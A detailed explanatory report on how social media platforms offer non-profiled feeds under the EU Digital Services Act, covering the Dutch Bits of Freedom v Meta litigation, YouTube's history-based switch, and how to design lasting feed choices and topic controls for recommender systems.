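Neither kind of followed feed works for someone who follows nobody. This is a much bigger problem for video apps than for friend networks. *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, a study of user control on TikTok, notes that new users of other social media services begin by choosing whom to friend or follow. TikTok instead begins by inferring new users' interests from signals such as how long they watch a video. Someone can therefore use TikTok for years without following enough accounts to fill a feed.

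Even people who follow plenty of accounts may run out of posts to see. Someone who watches an hour of 30-second videos a day needs 120 new videos, which means following 240 accounts if the average account posts every other day. Switching off recommendations can remove almost everything from an app built around strangers' videos, but it is only an inconvenience on Facebook, where followed content still makes up about half of the views in the US Feed.

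One sensible response is to help users build a list of accounts to follow when they switch recommendations off. The platform could ask which subjects interest them and show accounts in each, as long as it doesn't choose those accounts from their viewing history. Another is to add popular posts below those from followed accounts, separated by a visible line, though the Meta settlement seems to rule this out for US teenagers.

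Builders also need to check what appears at the end of the feed. Instagram's default feed can insert recommendations among followed posts or add them after the regular feed ends, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*. If an off switch stopped only the first kind, recommendations would reappear once the user had read everything else. It would be better to show a message saying there is nothing new.

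### Popular posts, search and blank pages

A list of popular items never runs out, and it can work without personal data about the viewer. In its draft guidelines on the DSA, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, says that a shop showing its bestsellers to every visitor is making a recommendation without processing personal data. A national list of popular videos is similar if everybody in the country gets the same list.

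The problem with a national list of popular videos is that hardly anyone has average tastes. If 2% of a country's users care about gardening, gardening videos will seldom reach the list, however much those users love them. Making a list for a smaller region or for each language helps a bit, but it leaves fewer good videos to choose from and makes the list easier to manipulate. Someone who buys enough fake likes to get a video onto a shared list reaches every user who depends on it.

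Popularity is usually a measure of engagement, too. If a platform counts comments, the political quarrel in post D could rise to the top of the popular list for the same reason that it topped the default feed. Switching recommendations off would then remove personalisation but keep the bias towards posts that provoke a reaction. A platform could instead rank posts by survey answers, limit the number on each subject, or have editors choose them, all without personalising the feed.

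A weakness of search is that it shows only what users already know to ask for. Search results can also be personalised. TikTok, for example, has had a separate setting for personalised search, according to a guide by Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund. A platform that offers search as the alternative to a personalised feed should therefore check that past viewing doesn't affect the results.

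An empty home page may suit people who switch recommendations off because they want to scroll less. To everyone else it looks like a fault or a penalty. Bits of Freedom made a related complaint in its Dutch case against Meta, arguing that users who chose the non-profiled feed got a noticeably different interface without essential functions. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the court agreed with the group's arguments. EU law also requires very large platforms to offer an alternative version of a recommender system, and a blank page probably does not count as one.

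Removing a surface, such as a tab for short videos, takes even more away from the user, because videos from followed accounts disappear along with the recommended ones. Removal would be a useful extra setting for people who dislike short videos, but it is a poor substitute for a version of the tab without profiling.

### What the platforms show

According to Meta's description from June 2026, Instagram's "Following" view shows posts from followed accounts, newest first and without recommendations. Tablet users have to choose "Latest" within it. Instagram also lets people snooze recommendations in the main feed, which removes posts from accounts they don't follow, but a separate system still orders posts from followed accounts by predicted interest. After defeating Meta's appeal, Bits of Freedom (2026) reported that most Instagram and Facebook users in the Netherlands have had a clearer choice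 between the profiled feed and a chronological one since the beginning of 2026.

Facebook's main feed has a similar chronological view, but its short videos are harder to get without profiling. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, also from June 2026, lists only one way to get "non-personalized" reels, typing a term into the search box in the Feeds tab. Searching is a poor substitute for an endless stream of videos. The Dutch court ordered Meta to make a non-profiled option directly accessible in the Reels section, so the search-only arrangement is more Meta's choice than a technical limit.

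TikTok shows popular videos when users switch off recommendations. In an August 2023 announcement quoted by Social Media Today, TikTok promised EU users For You and LIVE feeds of popular videos "from both the places where the user lives and around the world". Search would show popular results from the user's region in their preferred language, and the Following and Friends feeds would become chronological. An undated guide by Xnet, a Spanish digital rights group, describes a similar arrangement, with a "Popular" page in place of For You. TikTok may have changed how it chooses these videos since 2023.

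YouTube is the clearest example of an empty home page. If watch history is off and the user has no significant earlier history, the home page shows only the search bar and the menu, according to YouTube's help pages. Users can still open their subscriptions and find trending videos in the Explore menu. YouTube introduced the change in August 2023, according to Android Authority. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb reported complaints from people who had kept their history off for years, some since 2013, but whose home pages had only just gone blank. YouTube had probably still been using their old viewing data and no longer had enough of it.

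YouTube still recommends videos elsewhere when the home page is blank. The "Up next" list remains, based mainly on the current video, and YouTube describes its Shorts feed as personalised. Someone who wants no recommendations therefore has to stay on the subscriptions page and turn off autoplay.

Snapchat has let EU users opt out of personalisation in Discover and Spotlight, its two areas for public content, since Snap (2023) announced its changes for the DSA. It is unclear how Snapchat picks the replacement posts in 2026. When Sitra tested the option in 2024, it found photos and videos from friends mixed with "unfiltered posts from various other parties". Sitra called the result "effectively unusable" and gave it one point out of five.

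Sitra's ratings are now mostly of historical interest, and they reflected more than the quality of the replacement feeds. TikTok scored four out of five, apparently because the switch was permanent and the Following view became chronological, even though Sitra called its popular feed "pretty useless". Instagram and Facebook each scored three, before the Dutch ruling and the new option for US teenagers. But Sitra's two harshest comments about content were about feeds of strangers' posts, which fits the argument that such feeds are hard to do well without a profile of the user.

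### Which data a non-profiled feed can use

Whether a feed involves profiling depends on how it uses personal data, so using the same piece of data can count as profiling in one feed but not in another.

**Language** is the easiest case. A platform that shows Dutch posts because the user set the app to Dutch is following an instruction, but if it adds more Turkish videos because the user lingers on them, it is predicting a preference from behaviour.

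**Location** is similar. Using somebody's country to pick a national list evaluates very little about them, and platforms do this routinely. Snap, for instance, uses country of residence and preferred language to provide localised content. Precise movements can reveal much more. In a passage on advertising, the EDPB describes a company that infers religious beliefs from visits to places of worship, which is plainly profiling.

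**Current-session behaviour** is the hardest to classify. Suppose a viewer opens a video about pruning roses and the platform lists other videos about roses. If everyone who opens that video gets the same list, the platform is matching one video with others. If the platform uses the last ten videos to predict what this viewer will watch next, that would seem to be profiling, because the EDPB treats analysing behaviour to make predictions as profiling. Deleting the data when the app closes wouldn't change that. A list based only on the current video falls between these two cases, especially when autoplay chose the video.

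A cautious builder could require that two people with the same follows, settings and country get the same feed if they open the app at the same moment, whatever they have watched before. This is stricter than the law clearly demands, but it can at least be checked. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first DSA audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found no consensus among researchers on how to measure when a system has profiled someone, and no settled line between profiling and selection by popularity or novelty. The paper raises this mainly about advertising to minors, but a feed ranked by popularity has the same problem.

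### Safety filters and advertising

Safety filters should stay on. Most of them check the post or its author, so they don't need a profile of the viewer. Meta says Instagram's ranked feed removes posts that break its rules before it uses the viewer's signals. A chronological feed can use the same step. Blocks, muted accounts and hidden words should also stay in place, because the user asked for them.

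Platforms often handle borderline posts by only lowering their score, which has no effect in a chronological feed because it doesn't rank posts by score. The builder has to choose between removing such posts, putting them behind a warning and showing them normally. For followed accounts, a warning or normal display is usually defensible, since the user chose the source. A popular feed needs stricter rules because it sends strangers' posts to large numbers of people who didn't ask for them. Snap has long set a higher bar for content that it recommends. It also says it has strong moderation before publication in its public areas, according to a meeting report by Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU-backed online safety programme. Sitra may therefore have used "unfiltered" to mean badly selected more than unmoderated.

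Applying an age limit to a user's stated age is a simple rule, but estimating age from behaviour evaluates the person. A platform may have good legal reasons to estimate age for safety. It should then keep the estimate out of the ranking, except to remove material unsuitable for minors.

Advertising normally has its own switch. In November 2024 Meta began offering European users "less personalized ads" as a separate choice (Chan, 2024, *Worried about creepy ads on Instagram and Facebook?*), and Snap has also announced separate controls for ads and ordinary content. A user can therefore have a chronological feed with highly personalised ads between the posts. Many people won't expect this, so the off switch should have a sentence explaining it and a link to the advertising setting.

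### Does the profile keep growing?

A platform can stop using a person's profile to order their feed but keep adding to that profile. Sitra warned in 2024 that switching recommendations off would not stop social media companies from collecting behavioural data or profiling their users.

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a very large platform cannot lawfully collect and process personal data to profile a user for future recommendations while the non-profiled option is active, even to prepare for the user's return to the profiled feed. If somebody switches several times in one day, the platform must not profile them at any time they are in the non-profiled feed. It should also keep no history of their previous choices. The EDPB (2025) repeated the main rule in a factsheet that November.

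In its response to the draft, Meta objected that neither the DSA nor the GDPR contains such a prohibition. It argued that people are used to moving between algorithmic and chronological feeds and don't expect using one to make the other worse. Meta said that under the EDPB's rule, they would get a worse experience each time they switched back.

Meta's reading has some support in the text of Article 38, which requires an option that isn't "based on profiling" but doesn't directly regulate data collection. The EDPB reaches its stricter reading by adding the GDPR's principles on limiting the use of data. But Meta's practical objection seems overstated. Someone who spends a tenth of their time in the chronological feed would add roughly a tenth less new data to their profile, which is unlikely to ruin their recommendations. Someone who spends nearly all their time there would lose much more,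 but they have also given the clearest sign of not wanting a profile.

A platform can follow the EDPB's approach and still record some user activity. If a user likes a friend's photo while recommendations are off, the platform still has to show the like to the friend and add it to the total. It also needs some records for security. The platform can label every action with the feed mode in which it happened, and exclude actions from the non-profiled mode when it updates the user's profile. The advertising system needs the same barrier, because behaviour it collects under a separate permission could otherwise get back into the recommender system.

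Outsiders can't easily confirm that any of this happens. Solarova and colleagues point out that auditors can check that a non-profiled mode exists, but they can't tell with current methods whether it eliminates profiling or only reduces some of the data going in.

### Switching back and starting again

If the platform stops adding to a user's profile while recommendations are off, the simplest option when the user switches them back on is to use the old profile. This works well after a weekend, but after a year it may fill the feed with posts about a hobby the user has given up, or with the material that made them switch recommendations off. The platform could then ask whether to use the old profile or start afresh. The EDPB's draft forbids adding to the profile in the meantime but doesn't clearly require the platform to delete the existing one.

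Starting afresh is a reset, which is different from an off switch. A reset deletes what the system has learned and leaves recommendations on, so the system begins learning again from the next video. An off switch stops the system from using the profile and may leave the profile intact. YouTube's watch history controls show how the two combine:

| | Keep the old history | Delete the old history |
|---|---|---|
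| **History on** | Normal recommendations | A reset: recommendations rebuild from new viewing |
| **History off** | The home page can still draw on old viewing, while new videos add nothing to the history | Home page without recommendations |

Pausing the history is useful for temporary interests. YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* suggests it for someone researching a school project on a subject they don't care about. Deleting the history has a more lasting effect. YouTube's *View, delete or turn watch history on or off* says that future recommendations won't be based on the deleted videos.

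A person who deletes only their YouTube watch history may still see some recommendations based on old interests, because likes also affect recommendations and other activity in their Google account may too. Users have to manage these separately, along with "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" feedback and any request to see fewer Shorts.

This separation is inconvenient but partly justified, because somebody who wants to clear a month of late-night viewing from their YouTube history may still want to keep the channels they rejected out of their recommendations. A well-designed reset would delete in one step everything the system had inferred, then list the user's explicit instructions and let them choose which to keep.

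## Where to put the switch and how to make the choice last

A non-profiled feed helps people only if they can find it and still have it the next time they open the app. Meta has been in litigation over both points in the Dutch courts since September 2025. That case, Bits of Freedom v Meta, gives builders the most detailed account so far of what the DSA's requirement for a "directly and easily accessible" choice means in a working app. Two complaints to regulators, one about Meta and one about YouTube, add step-by-step records of the interfaces.

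### Counting the steps

In April 2025 Bits of Freedom, Convocation Research + Design, EDRi and GFF complained about Facebook and Instagram to Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, on behalf of an Irish user. Their *Complaint against Meta Platforms* reports tests of the apps in February 2024, July 2024 and March 2025. In Facebook's mobile app, the user had to open the menu, choose "Feeds" and go to a separate page. Between the last two tests, Meta moved the "Feeds" box from the bottom of the menu page to the top but otherwise left the route much the same.

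EDRi did a similar exercise with YouTube in February 2026 and complained to the Belgian regulator the following month.

| Interface | Tested | Steps to the non-profiled option | Way back to the profiled feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, mobile | March 2025 | 2 | Automatic when the app restarts |
| Facebook, desktop | March 2025 | 3 | Automatic on the next visit |
| Facebook, mobile | March 2025 | 4 | Automatic when the app restarts |
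| YouTube, web | February 2026 | At least 5 | 2 |
| YouTube, Android | February 2026 | 7 | 2 |

YouTube requires the most steps in this table, but users have to take those seven steps only once. Someone who opened Facebook's mobile app ten times a day needed 40 steps a day to keep a choice they had already made. A switch that lasts is therefore much better than one that resets itself, even if it is slightly awkward to use.

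The label also affects whether people find the feed. The four organisations pointed out that the name "Feeds" doesn't indicate that the page is chronological. Users could work that out only from the small timestamps on the posts, so the people most likely to find the feed were those who already knew about it.

### What the Amsterdam court ordered

Bits of Freedom served its summons on Meta on 8 September 2025. It wanted changes before the Dutch parliamentary election on 29 October, so it used a fast-track procedure in which a judge can order interim measures. Fabbri lists four complaints:

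- Users couldn't reach the non-profiled option directly and easily.
- The apps returned to the profiled feed at the start of every session and when users moved between sections.
- Users had no way to make a choice that lasted.
- Users who chose the non-profiled feed lost essential functions.

The published extract of the summons, Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), gives examples. People who wanted to check their notifications or direct messages had to go back to the profiled feed first. If they sorted the comments under one post chronologically, the setting did not carry over to the next post. The chronological feed also had a prominent arrow leading back to the profiled one.

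The judge ruled on 2 October 2025 that Meta had breached the DSA. In the passages that Fabbri quotes, the judge reasoned that users choose a non-profiled feed deliberately, and that moving to another part of the app isn't a deliberate decision to undo that choice. The judge said that making people choose again each time they open the app "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy", and therefore found that Meta had breached both the ban on manipulative design and the rule on accessible choices. The judge also connected users' autonomy with the election, because choosing a recommender system is part of the freedom to gather information.

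The DSA's wording supports the judge on persistence. The Act gives users the right to change their preferred option "at any time", and that phrase would be pointless if the option expired by itself, as the four organisations had argued in their Irish complaint.

On access, the judge assessed each screen separately. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* reports the results:

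| Screen | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Pass on iPhone and the website; fail on Android, where the switch was behind the logo | Fail: the chronological view was in a separate part of the menu |
| Comments | Pass | Pass: users could change "Most relevant" to "Latest" |
| Reels | Fail: the switch was behind a label or appeared only after a swipe | Fail: the Reels feed had no non-profiled version, and a search page was no substitute |

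The number of taps doesn't explain these results. Instagram users on an iPhone tapped a small arrow beside "For you" and chose "Following". On Android they tapped the Instagram logo instead, which was probably no more work, but nothing on the screen showed that the logo opened a menu.

The judge ordered Meta to do two things within two weeks. It had to keep a user's choice of a non-profiled recommender system when the user goes to another section or closes and reopens the app or website. It also had to make that choice directly and easily accessible on every screen that had failed this requirement. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day or part of a day on which it didn't fully comply, up to €5 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €250,000 a day, up to €100 million.

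The judge refused some of the other demands, so Meta didn't have to put the word "Profiled" on its screens, show a pop-up about the alternative or publish more about its ranking criteria. The judge also made no order about the functions people lose when they leave the profiled feed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) later explained that the judge had found that Bits of Freedom hadn't connected any of its demands to that complaint. Fabbri therefore overstates the result on this point in writing that the court agreed with the group's arguments. Whether a platform may remove those functions is still an open question in this case. The order on persistence does solve the most irritating example, since a visit to the message inbox may no longer undo the choice.

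### How long the work took

Bits of Freedom had argued that two weeks was enough because the changes affected only the interface and settings. It noted that X, Bluesky, LinkedIn and Strava already had lasting settings, and that Instagram's website showed the options directly. Meta replied that the orders would require radical changes to its platforms and take at least six to twelve months.

Later that month, Meta asked for a suspension until 31 January 2026, which implied about four months of work. It told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) that the changes affected the core of its systems, had to meet privacy and security rules, and needed testing as well as approval from Apple and Google. The court suspended the orders until 31 December, using a three-month period that Meta had mentioned. Bits of Freedom had suggested a quicker temporary fix, but the court thought it would save little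 time and carry much greater risks.

Meta launched the changes on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the ruling and six days after the suspension ended. About 4% of users were due to keep the old interface until mid-March while Meta dealt with bugs and other technical problems. Facebook's Dutch audience was about 9.9 million according to the summons, so 4% would be roughly 400,000 people on Facebook alone.

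Neither side's estimate was very accurate. Most users got the new interface in about half of Meta's minimum time. But counting the remaining 4%, the rollout took more than five months, which is close to six. Fabbri argues that Meta's estimate, together with its request that any order lapse after the election, signalled that it did not intend to comply at all. This is possible, but lawyers often make fallback arguments that don't fit together well, and the delay in reaching the last users suggests that the work was harder than Bits of Freedom had claimed.

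Meta withdrew its substantive objections one working day before the appeal hearing in January, according to Bits of Freedom. It still disagreed with the finding and said it would contest it in full proceedings. The appeal judgment of 10 March 2026 therefore dealt mostly with urgency and money. Meta argued that the case was no longer urgent once the election was over. The court disagreed, because the claims concerned a continuing breach and users' freedom to gather information, which matters outside elections too.

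The court also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old maximum after 50 days, and further delay would have cost it nothing more. It would reach the new maximum after 100 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million, which would have taken 1,000 days to reach.

The court rejected the group's argument that the small arrow beside "For you" wasn't clear enough and that users needed written text. It accepted Meta's explanation that people commonly recognise the symbol as a drop-down menu. This was a provisional judgment about what is plausible, and nobody seems to have given the court results from a test with real users. A designer could easily avoid the dispute by adding the words "Choose your feed" beside the arrow.

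Meta then took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but won't re-examine the facts. Bits of Freedom announced the appeal in May 2026, and the Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Fabbri notes that Dutch users may get the same version as the rest of the EU again if Meta wins.

Meta's apps now appear to comply with all the court orders, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's"), an August 2026 post. The group was still in talks about whether Meta had complied on time.

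### YouTube's combined switch

YouTube has no separate switch for profiled recommendations. To stop these recommendations, users have to turn off YouTube History, the feature that lets them find videos they have already watched. EDRi found no mention of a feed without profiling in the account set-up screens or the settings menus, though they do include a warning that turning history off "may limit or disable more personalised experiences across Google services".

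Users who make this choice can pause their viewing history without deleting it, contrary to EDRi's claim that they lose all their past viewing data. But someone with years of old viewing may also have to delete it to escape profiling, which would make the switch much more burdensome than the five or seven steps alone.

The link between the two settings keeps new viewing out of the history, roughly as the EDPB would want. But YouTube could get much the same benefit by keeping the history for the user's own use and stopping the recommender system from reading it.

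Turning recommendations back on is much easier than turning them off. YouTube's blank home page always shows a prompt to turn history back on, which takes two clicks. The settings also label history "paused", never "off", so the choice looks temporary. Explaining why the page is blank is reasonable, but one sentence would be enough. A button that appears on every visit goes further, and EDRi compares it with the repeated requests that the DSA treats as possible manipulation.

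YouTube does better than Meta did in one respect, since it doesn't reverse the user's choice automatically. Meta's old design was worse than a nagging prompt because it undid the choice without the user agreeing.

### A matter for courts or regulators?

Meta has argued that the dispute belongs to "the European Commission and regulators at the European levels", not national courts. This argument has some practical merit, because the DSA is meant to work the same way across the EU and a company could face 27 different views of what counts as easy access. Meta already has to maintain a Dutch version of its apps because of an interim ruling that a higher court may overturn.

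The legal side is weaker. In Kathmann, Karremans and Van Marum's *Vragen van het lid Kathmann* (2025), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, the Dutch government said that the DSA allows civil cases, including collective ones, alongside supervision by regulators. It also denied that the judge had created a stricter national standard, saying the ruling only interpreted existing EU rules. The EU's Court of Justice has the final word on their meaning.

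Waiting for regulators would also have taken a long time. The Commission still had no official interpretation of the access rule when Fabbri wrote in 2026. In August 2025 it was looking for outside experts to help it understand, among other things, how often people use such settings.

The two routes have had very different results so far. In the Netherlands, a court order with a deadline and a daily penalty got most users a new interface within four months of the summons. The Irish complaint made similar arguments about the same apps, but eleven months later, in March 2026, Bits of Freedom said that Meta was still breaking the law in other European countries. In a more recent complaint about YouTube, EDRi asked the Belgian regulator to involve the Commission. Users were still reporting blank home pages a month later, though that was too soon to expect much.

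### Why a stored choice is hard to honour

The user's choice is easy to store as one small database entry, but it is hard to make every ranking system check that entry and apply it.

Home, Reels and comments each have their own ranking process. If each also has its own setting, the user has to find three switches. A single setting for everything is simpler, but it prevents users from combining a chronological home page with personalised videos. The best arrangement is probably one main switch with optional exceptions, much like Instagram's version for US teenagers. The Dutch order's requirement to keep a choice when the user moves to another section could mean that Home stays chronological after a visit to Reels, or that Reels has to change too.

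To open faster, an app may show posts it loaded earlier or request new ones before it has checked the user's choice. The check can also fail. Suppose 400,000 people have switched recommendations off, each opens the app ten times a day, and the check fails once in every 1,000 openings. If the app falls back on the default feed, it will show the wrong feed 4,000 times a day. It should instead keep a copy of the last choice on the device and use that. When the user changes the setting, the app also has to discard any posts it loaded under the old one.

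A choice saved only on a phone won't carry over to the user's laptop, so the platform should save it to their account. If the user changes the setting on a phone that is offline and later changes it on a laptop, the platform should keep the more recent choice. This requires storing the time of the change, but not a history of earlier choices. Old versions of the app may not have the switch, but the platform's servers can still send them the feed the user chose.

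**Logged-out use** is harder because there is no account to store the choice in. A website can save the choice in the browser, but it will be lost if the visitor clears the browser's data or uses a private window. The only reliable solution is to make the non-profiled feed the default for logged-out visitors. When they log in, a choice saved in the account should take priority over one saved in the browser. If the account has none, the site could carry over the choice made in the browser.

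Finally, platforms usually release a new feature to a small group, look for faults and then extend it to more users. They also often show different versions to different groups to see which works best. This is good engineering practice, but in early 2026 it left Bits of Freedom unsure whether an odd screen was an experiment, a bug or a sign that Meta had applied the orders only to some users. When Bits of Freedom asked whether Meta could reduce the 4% or shorten the delay, it got no meaningful answer.

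A few test accounts could easily miss a group of that size. If 4% of users have the old interface, 25 randomly chosen accounts have a 36% chance of including none of them, and a tester needs 74 accounts for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The platform can count these users directly. It could also let them ask for the new interface, so that those who want the switch don't have to wait for it.

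### A checklist for the switch

The checks below are based on the Dutch orders and the problems raised in the two complaints. Some are stricter than the law. For instance, the two-tap limit comes from the Instagram home screen that the Amsterdam court accepted, while the US settlement with Meta allows three gestures for some other settings. The last two columns apply the checks to YouTube as EDRi documented it in February 2026.

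| Check | Pass if | YouTube | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | The switch is on the same screen as the feed | It is in the account settings | Fail |
| Steps | The user needs no more than two taps and no scrolling | Five on the web, seven on Android | Fail |
| Label | A new user can tell what the switch does before pressing it | The label refers to history and doesn't mention a non-profiled feed | Fail |
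| Coverage | Every screen with recommendations has a non-profiled version | Suggestions appear beside a playing video, but the home page is blank | Fail |
| Reopening | The choice is still active after the user closes and reopens the app | The blank page and its prompt are there on every visit, so the choice lasts | Pass |
| Devices | A choice made on the phone also applies on the website and other devices | No documented test | Unknown |
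| Other functions | Everything unrelated to ranking still works | The user loses the record of newly watched videos | Fail |
| Way back | Returning takes about as many steps as leaving, and the app doesn't keep asking | Two steps back, with a permanent prompt | Fail |
| Rollout | Every user has the switch, including those in experiments | No documented test | Unknown |

YouTube could fix most of these failures by adding a small drop-down menu next to the search bar, independent of the watch history, as EDRi suggests. The switch would be easier to find and take fewer steps, and people could use it without losing their history. With a clear label and no permanent prompt, it would also pass the checks on labels and prompts. Coverage would take more work because YouTube would need something to put on the home page. EDRi suggests a list of the videos that other users have watched most in the past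 hour, day or week.

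## Letting users add and remove topics

To build a topic control, a platform has to choose a list of topics, label every post, match the labels to each user's requests and then adjust the ranking. The adjustment is simple arithmetic. The hardest parts are labelling posts correctly and finding enough posts on a topic the user has just asked for.

TikTok's Manage Topics gives every user the same short list of subjects with a slider for each, and a separate tool filters out videos by keyword. Instagram's Your Algorithm instead generates a list of topics for each user, who can then edit it.

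### Choosing the topics

TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) describes a list of "over 10 popular topics", including travel, nature and sports. A short fixed list is easy to understand, translate and test. The platform can define each topic, collect a few thousand example videos and measure how often its labels are right. But users can't express detailed preferences with so few topics. Someone who loves football and is tired of marathon training videos has only one slider for sports, so they can't ask for more of one and less of the other.

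Instagram starts with topics based on what the user has been watching. Goodwin's *Instagram’s new ‘Your Algorithm’ tool could boost discovery for brands* lists examples such as sports, thrifting, horror movies, chess, college football and "day in the life". Users can ask for more or less of each topic or type in their own. According to Goodwin's *Instagram now lets users tell the algorithm what they want*, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, says that large language models made this possible because they can describe clusters of similar content in plain language. Recommender systems could already group similar posts, but the groups had no names that a user could read.

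A generated name only summarises the group, though. If a cluster named "chess" is mostly clips of fast games in parks, removing it might leave chess lessons in the feed. The list can also reveal private information. Someone who has watched a lot of videos about divorce may not want others to see that word on their screen, so a builder should keep sensitive subjects off the generated list and let users find them by searching.

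The type of topic list also matters when users switch off recommendations. A platform could probably offer a fixed list in a non-profiled feed, but not one inferred from viewing history.

A reasonable compromise is a fixed catalogue of a few thousand topics. The app would show each user the 20 that appear most often in their feed and let them search for the rest. Each topic would have the same definition for every user, so the platform could test its labels. The football fan could see less marathon training without also seeing less football.

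Some useful controls filter content by something other than topic. Pinterest has added a setting that lets parents limit AI-generated content in their teenagers' recommendations, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Pinterest Gives Parents a Say in How Much AI Content Teens See*. This requires labelling how an image was made, which is a different problem from recognising what it shows.

### Labelling posts and matching them to requests

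The platform next needs a classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories. For a video, the classifier can draw on three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the system can extract | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Captions, hashtags and words on the screen | The caption is a joke, or there isn't one |
| Sound | Speech, turned into text, and music | A popular song plays over videos on every subject |
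| Image | Objects, places and actions | Two people on a sofa could be discussing anything |

Combining text, speech and pictures works best. A video captioned "day 12" could be about dieting, a holiday or learning the violin, but the speech and pictures will usually show which. Text alone is cheaper and easier to explain. TikTok's keyword filters cover captions, hashtags and descriptions, according to Boorghani's *TikTok gives everyone more control over what's on their For You page*. If the filter uses only those, it will miss a dieting video captioned "day 12".

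The classifier gives each post a probability for every topic. The cooking video in the invented feed, post E, might get 0.96 for cooking and 0.15 for fitness. The platform applies a topic's label if its probability is above a threshold, say 0.5. It can label each post once, at upload, and use those labels in every viewer's feed.

Matching labels to a user's list is easy if the user picked the topics from a catalogue, but harder if they typed them. Someone who types "courgettes" probably wants vegetable gardening and perhaps some recipes, so the system has to compare meanings as well as spellings. It should then show the user which topics it matched. If it finds nothing suitable, showing an error message is better than saving a request that will have no effect.

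Outsiders know little about how well the platforms do any of this. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed the controls on the five platforms most popular with teenagers and identified nine common types. The Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* quotes Moy as writing that there is "little understanding of how these platforms label content" or of how the tools alter feeds.

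### Removing a topic

Suppose the user with the six posts asks for less politics. The label applies to post B, from a news page the user follows, and post D, the quarrel between strangers. Halving both scores takes D from 0.70 to 0.35 and B from 0.45 to 0.225:

| Setting | Resulting feed |
|---|---|
| No change | D, C, B, A, E, F |
| Halve all politics | C, A, D, E, B, F |
| Remove all politics | C, A, E, F |
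| Halve recommended politics only | C, B, A, D, E, F |
| Remove recommended politics only | C, B, A, E, F |

Halving all politics also drops the news page from third to fifth, even though the user chose to follow it. Limiting the control to recommended content avoids this. TikTok's Manage Topics works this way and doesn't affect the accounts a user follows, according to Lindsey Gamble's *TikTok's New 'Manage Topics' Feature Lets Users Fine-Tune Their For You Feed*. This seems the better default, and users who also want less politics from the accounts they follow could tick a second box.

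The multiplier of one half is also arbitrary. The quarrel falls below the cooking video only if the multiplier is less than about 0.47, and below the gardening notice only if it is less than about 0.17. A slider with five positions could use multipliers of 0.1, 0.4, 1, 2 and 4, but the designer would have to test them on many real feeds, because the same multiplier can change one feed a lot and another very little.

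Multiplying a post's score can even do the opposite of what the user asked. On platforms that subtract points for unwelcome reactions, a post's total score can be negative. Halving a score of −0.4 gives −0.2, which moves the post up. The builder needs to either shift all scores above zero before multiplying or subtract a fixed amount instead.

A weight also doesn't guarantee any particular amount of a topic. If most of the strongest candidates are political, the feed may still be full of politics after the system halves their scores. A cap, such as at most one political post in every ten, is easier to explain and check, and is probably closer to what people mean by "less".

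A filter is the right tool when users want no posts at all on a topic. It needs no extra search, because the system only has to drop the unwanted posts from the candidates it has already fetched. Even if 60% of the 1,500 items that Instagram's Explore fetches were political, a filter would leave 600, which is plenty for one visit. The filter should run before the light model picks the best 100, because filtering afterwards might leave the same user with 40 posts or fewer.

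### Adding a topic

Suppose the user asks for more cooking. Doubling the score of post E, a cooking video, from 0.33 to 0.66 moves it from fifth place to second, just below the quarrel at 0.70. This works reasonably well, but only because the system had already fetched a cooking video.

Someone who has never watched a gardening video may have no gardening posts among their candidates, in which case increasing the topic's weight has no effect. Adding a topic, unlike removing one, therefore requires a new search.

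When a user adds a topic such as gardening, the platform can find posts about it in at least two ways. It can use a classifier to label recent posts by topic, keep an index of them, and take some good ones listed under gardening. Or it can convert the word "gardening" into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and look for the posts whose embeddings are closest. The index is easier to check but depends entirely on the classifier's labels. Embeddings can find posts that the classifier missed, but may also bring in some that are only loosely related.

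Fetching isn't enough by itself. Suppose the search finds two gardening videos, G and H:

| Post | p(like) | p(comment) | Normal score | Doubled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G: Pruning roses | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| H: Growing beans | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| F: Gardening club notice | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

At their normal scores, all three gardening posts come last, and in a real feed with hundreds of candidates the user would never reach them. The predictions are low partly because the system has no record of this user enjoying a gardening video. With doubled scores, the order becomes D, C, G, B, A, E, H, F, so one gardening post is near the top and the user could scroll to the other two.

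Meta already uses one kind of stated preference at both stages. According to Meta, the model that learns from survey answers about Reels helps fetch more videos that match people's true interests and supplies an input to the final score. A topic control could work the same way. The builder should also reserve some of the places that the light model passes on, for example five of the 100, so that the new posts reach the final scoring, where the extra weight can help them.

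YouTube has tested a design that avoids much of this competition by letting users keep up to eight custom feeds and switch between them at the top of the home page (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube enables users to create multiple custom feeds*). In a separate gardening feed, a video on pruning roses competes only with other gardening videos. But users have to remember to open that feed, and those who mostly scroll the main feed will see no difference there.

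### What labelling errors cost

Even a good classifier makes mistakes that users will notice. Suppose a user has asked to see no posts about dieting, and 10 of the 200 candidates for their feed are about it. A classifier that catches 90% of dieting posts and wrongly flags 3% of the rest will remove nine of the 10. It will also remove about six of the 190 other posts, so roughly two in every five posts it removes will have nothing to do with dieting.

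The rarer the topic, the larger the share of removals that are mistakes. If only two of the 200 posts were about dieting, the same classifier would correctly remove about two posts and still wrongly remove about six, so three quarters of its removals would be mistakes. A classifier can therefore look very accurate in a test with equal numbers of dieting and other posts but perform badly in a real feed.
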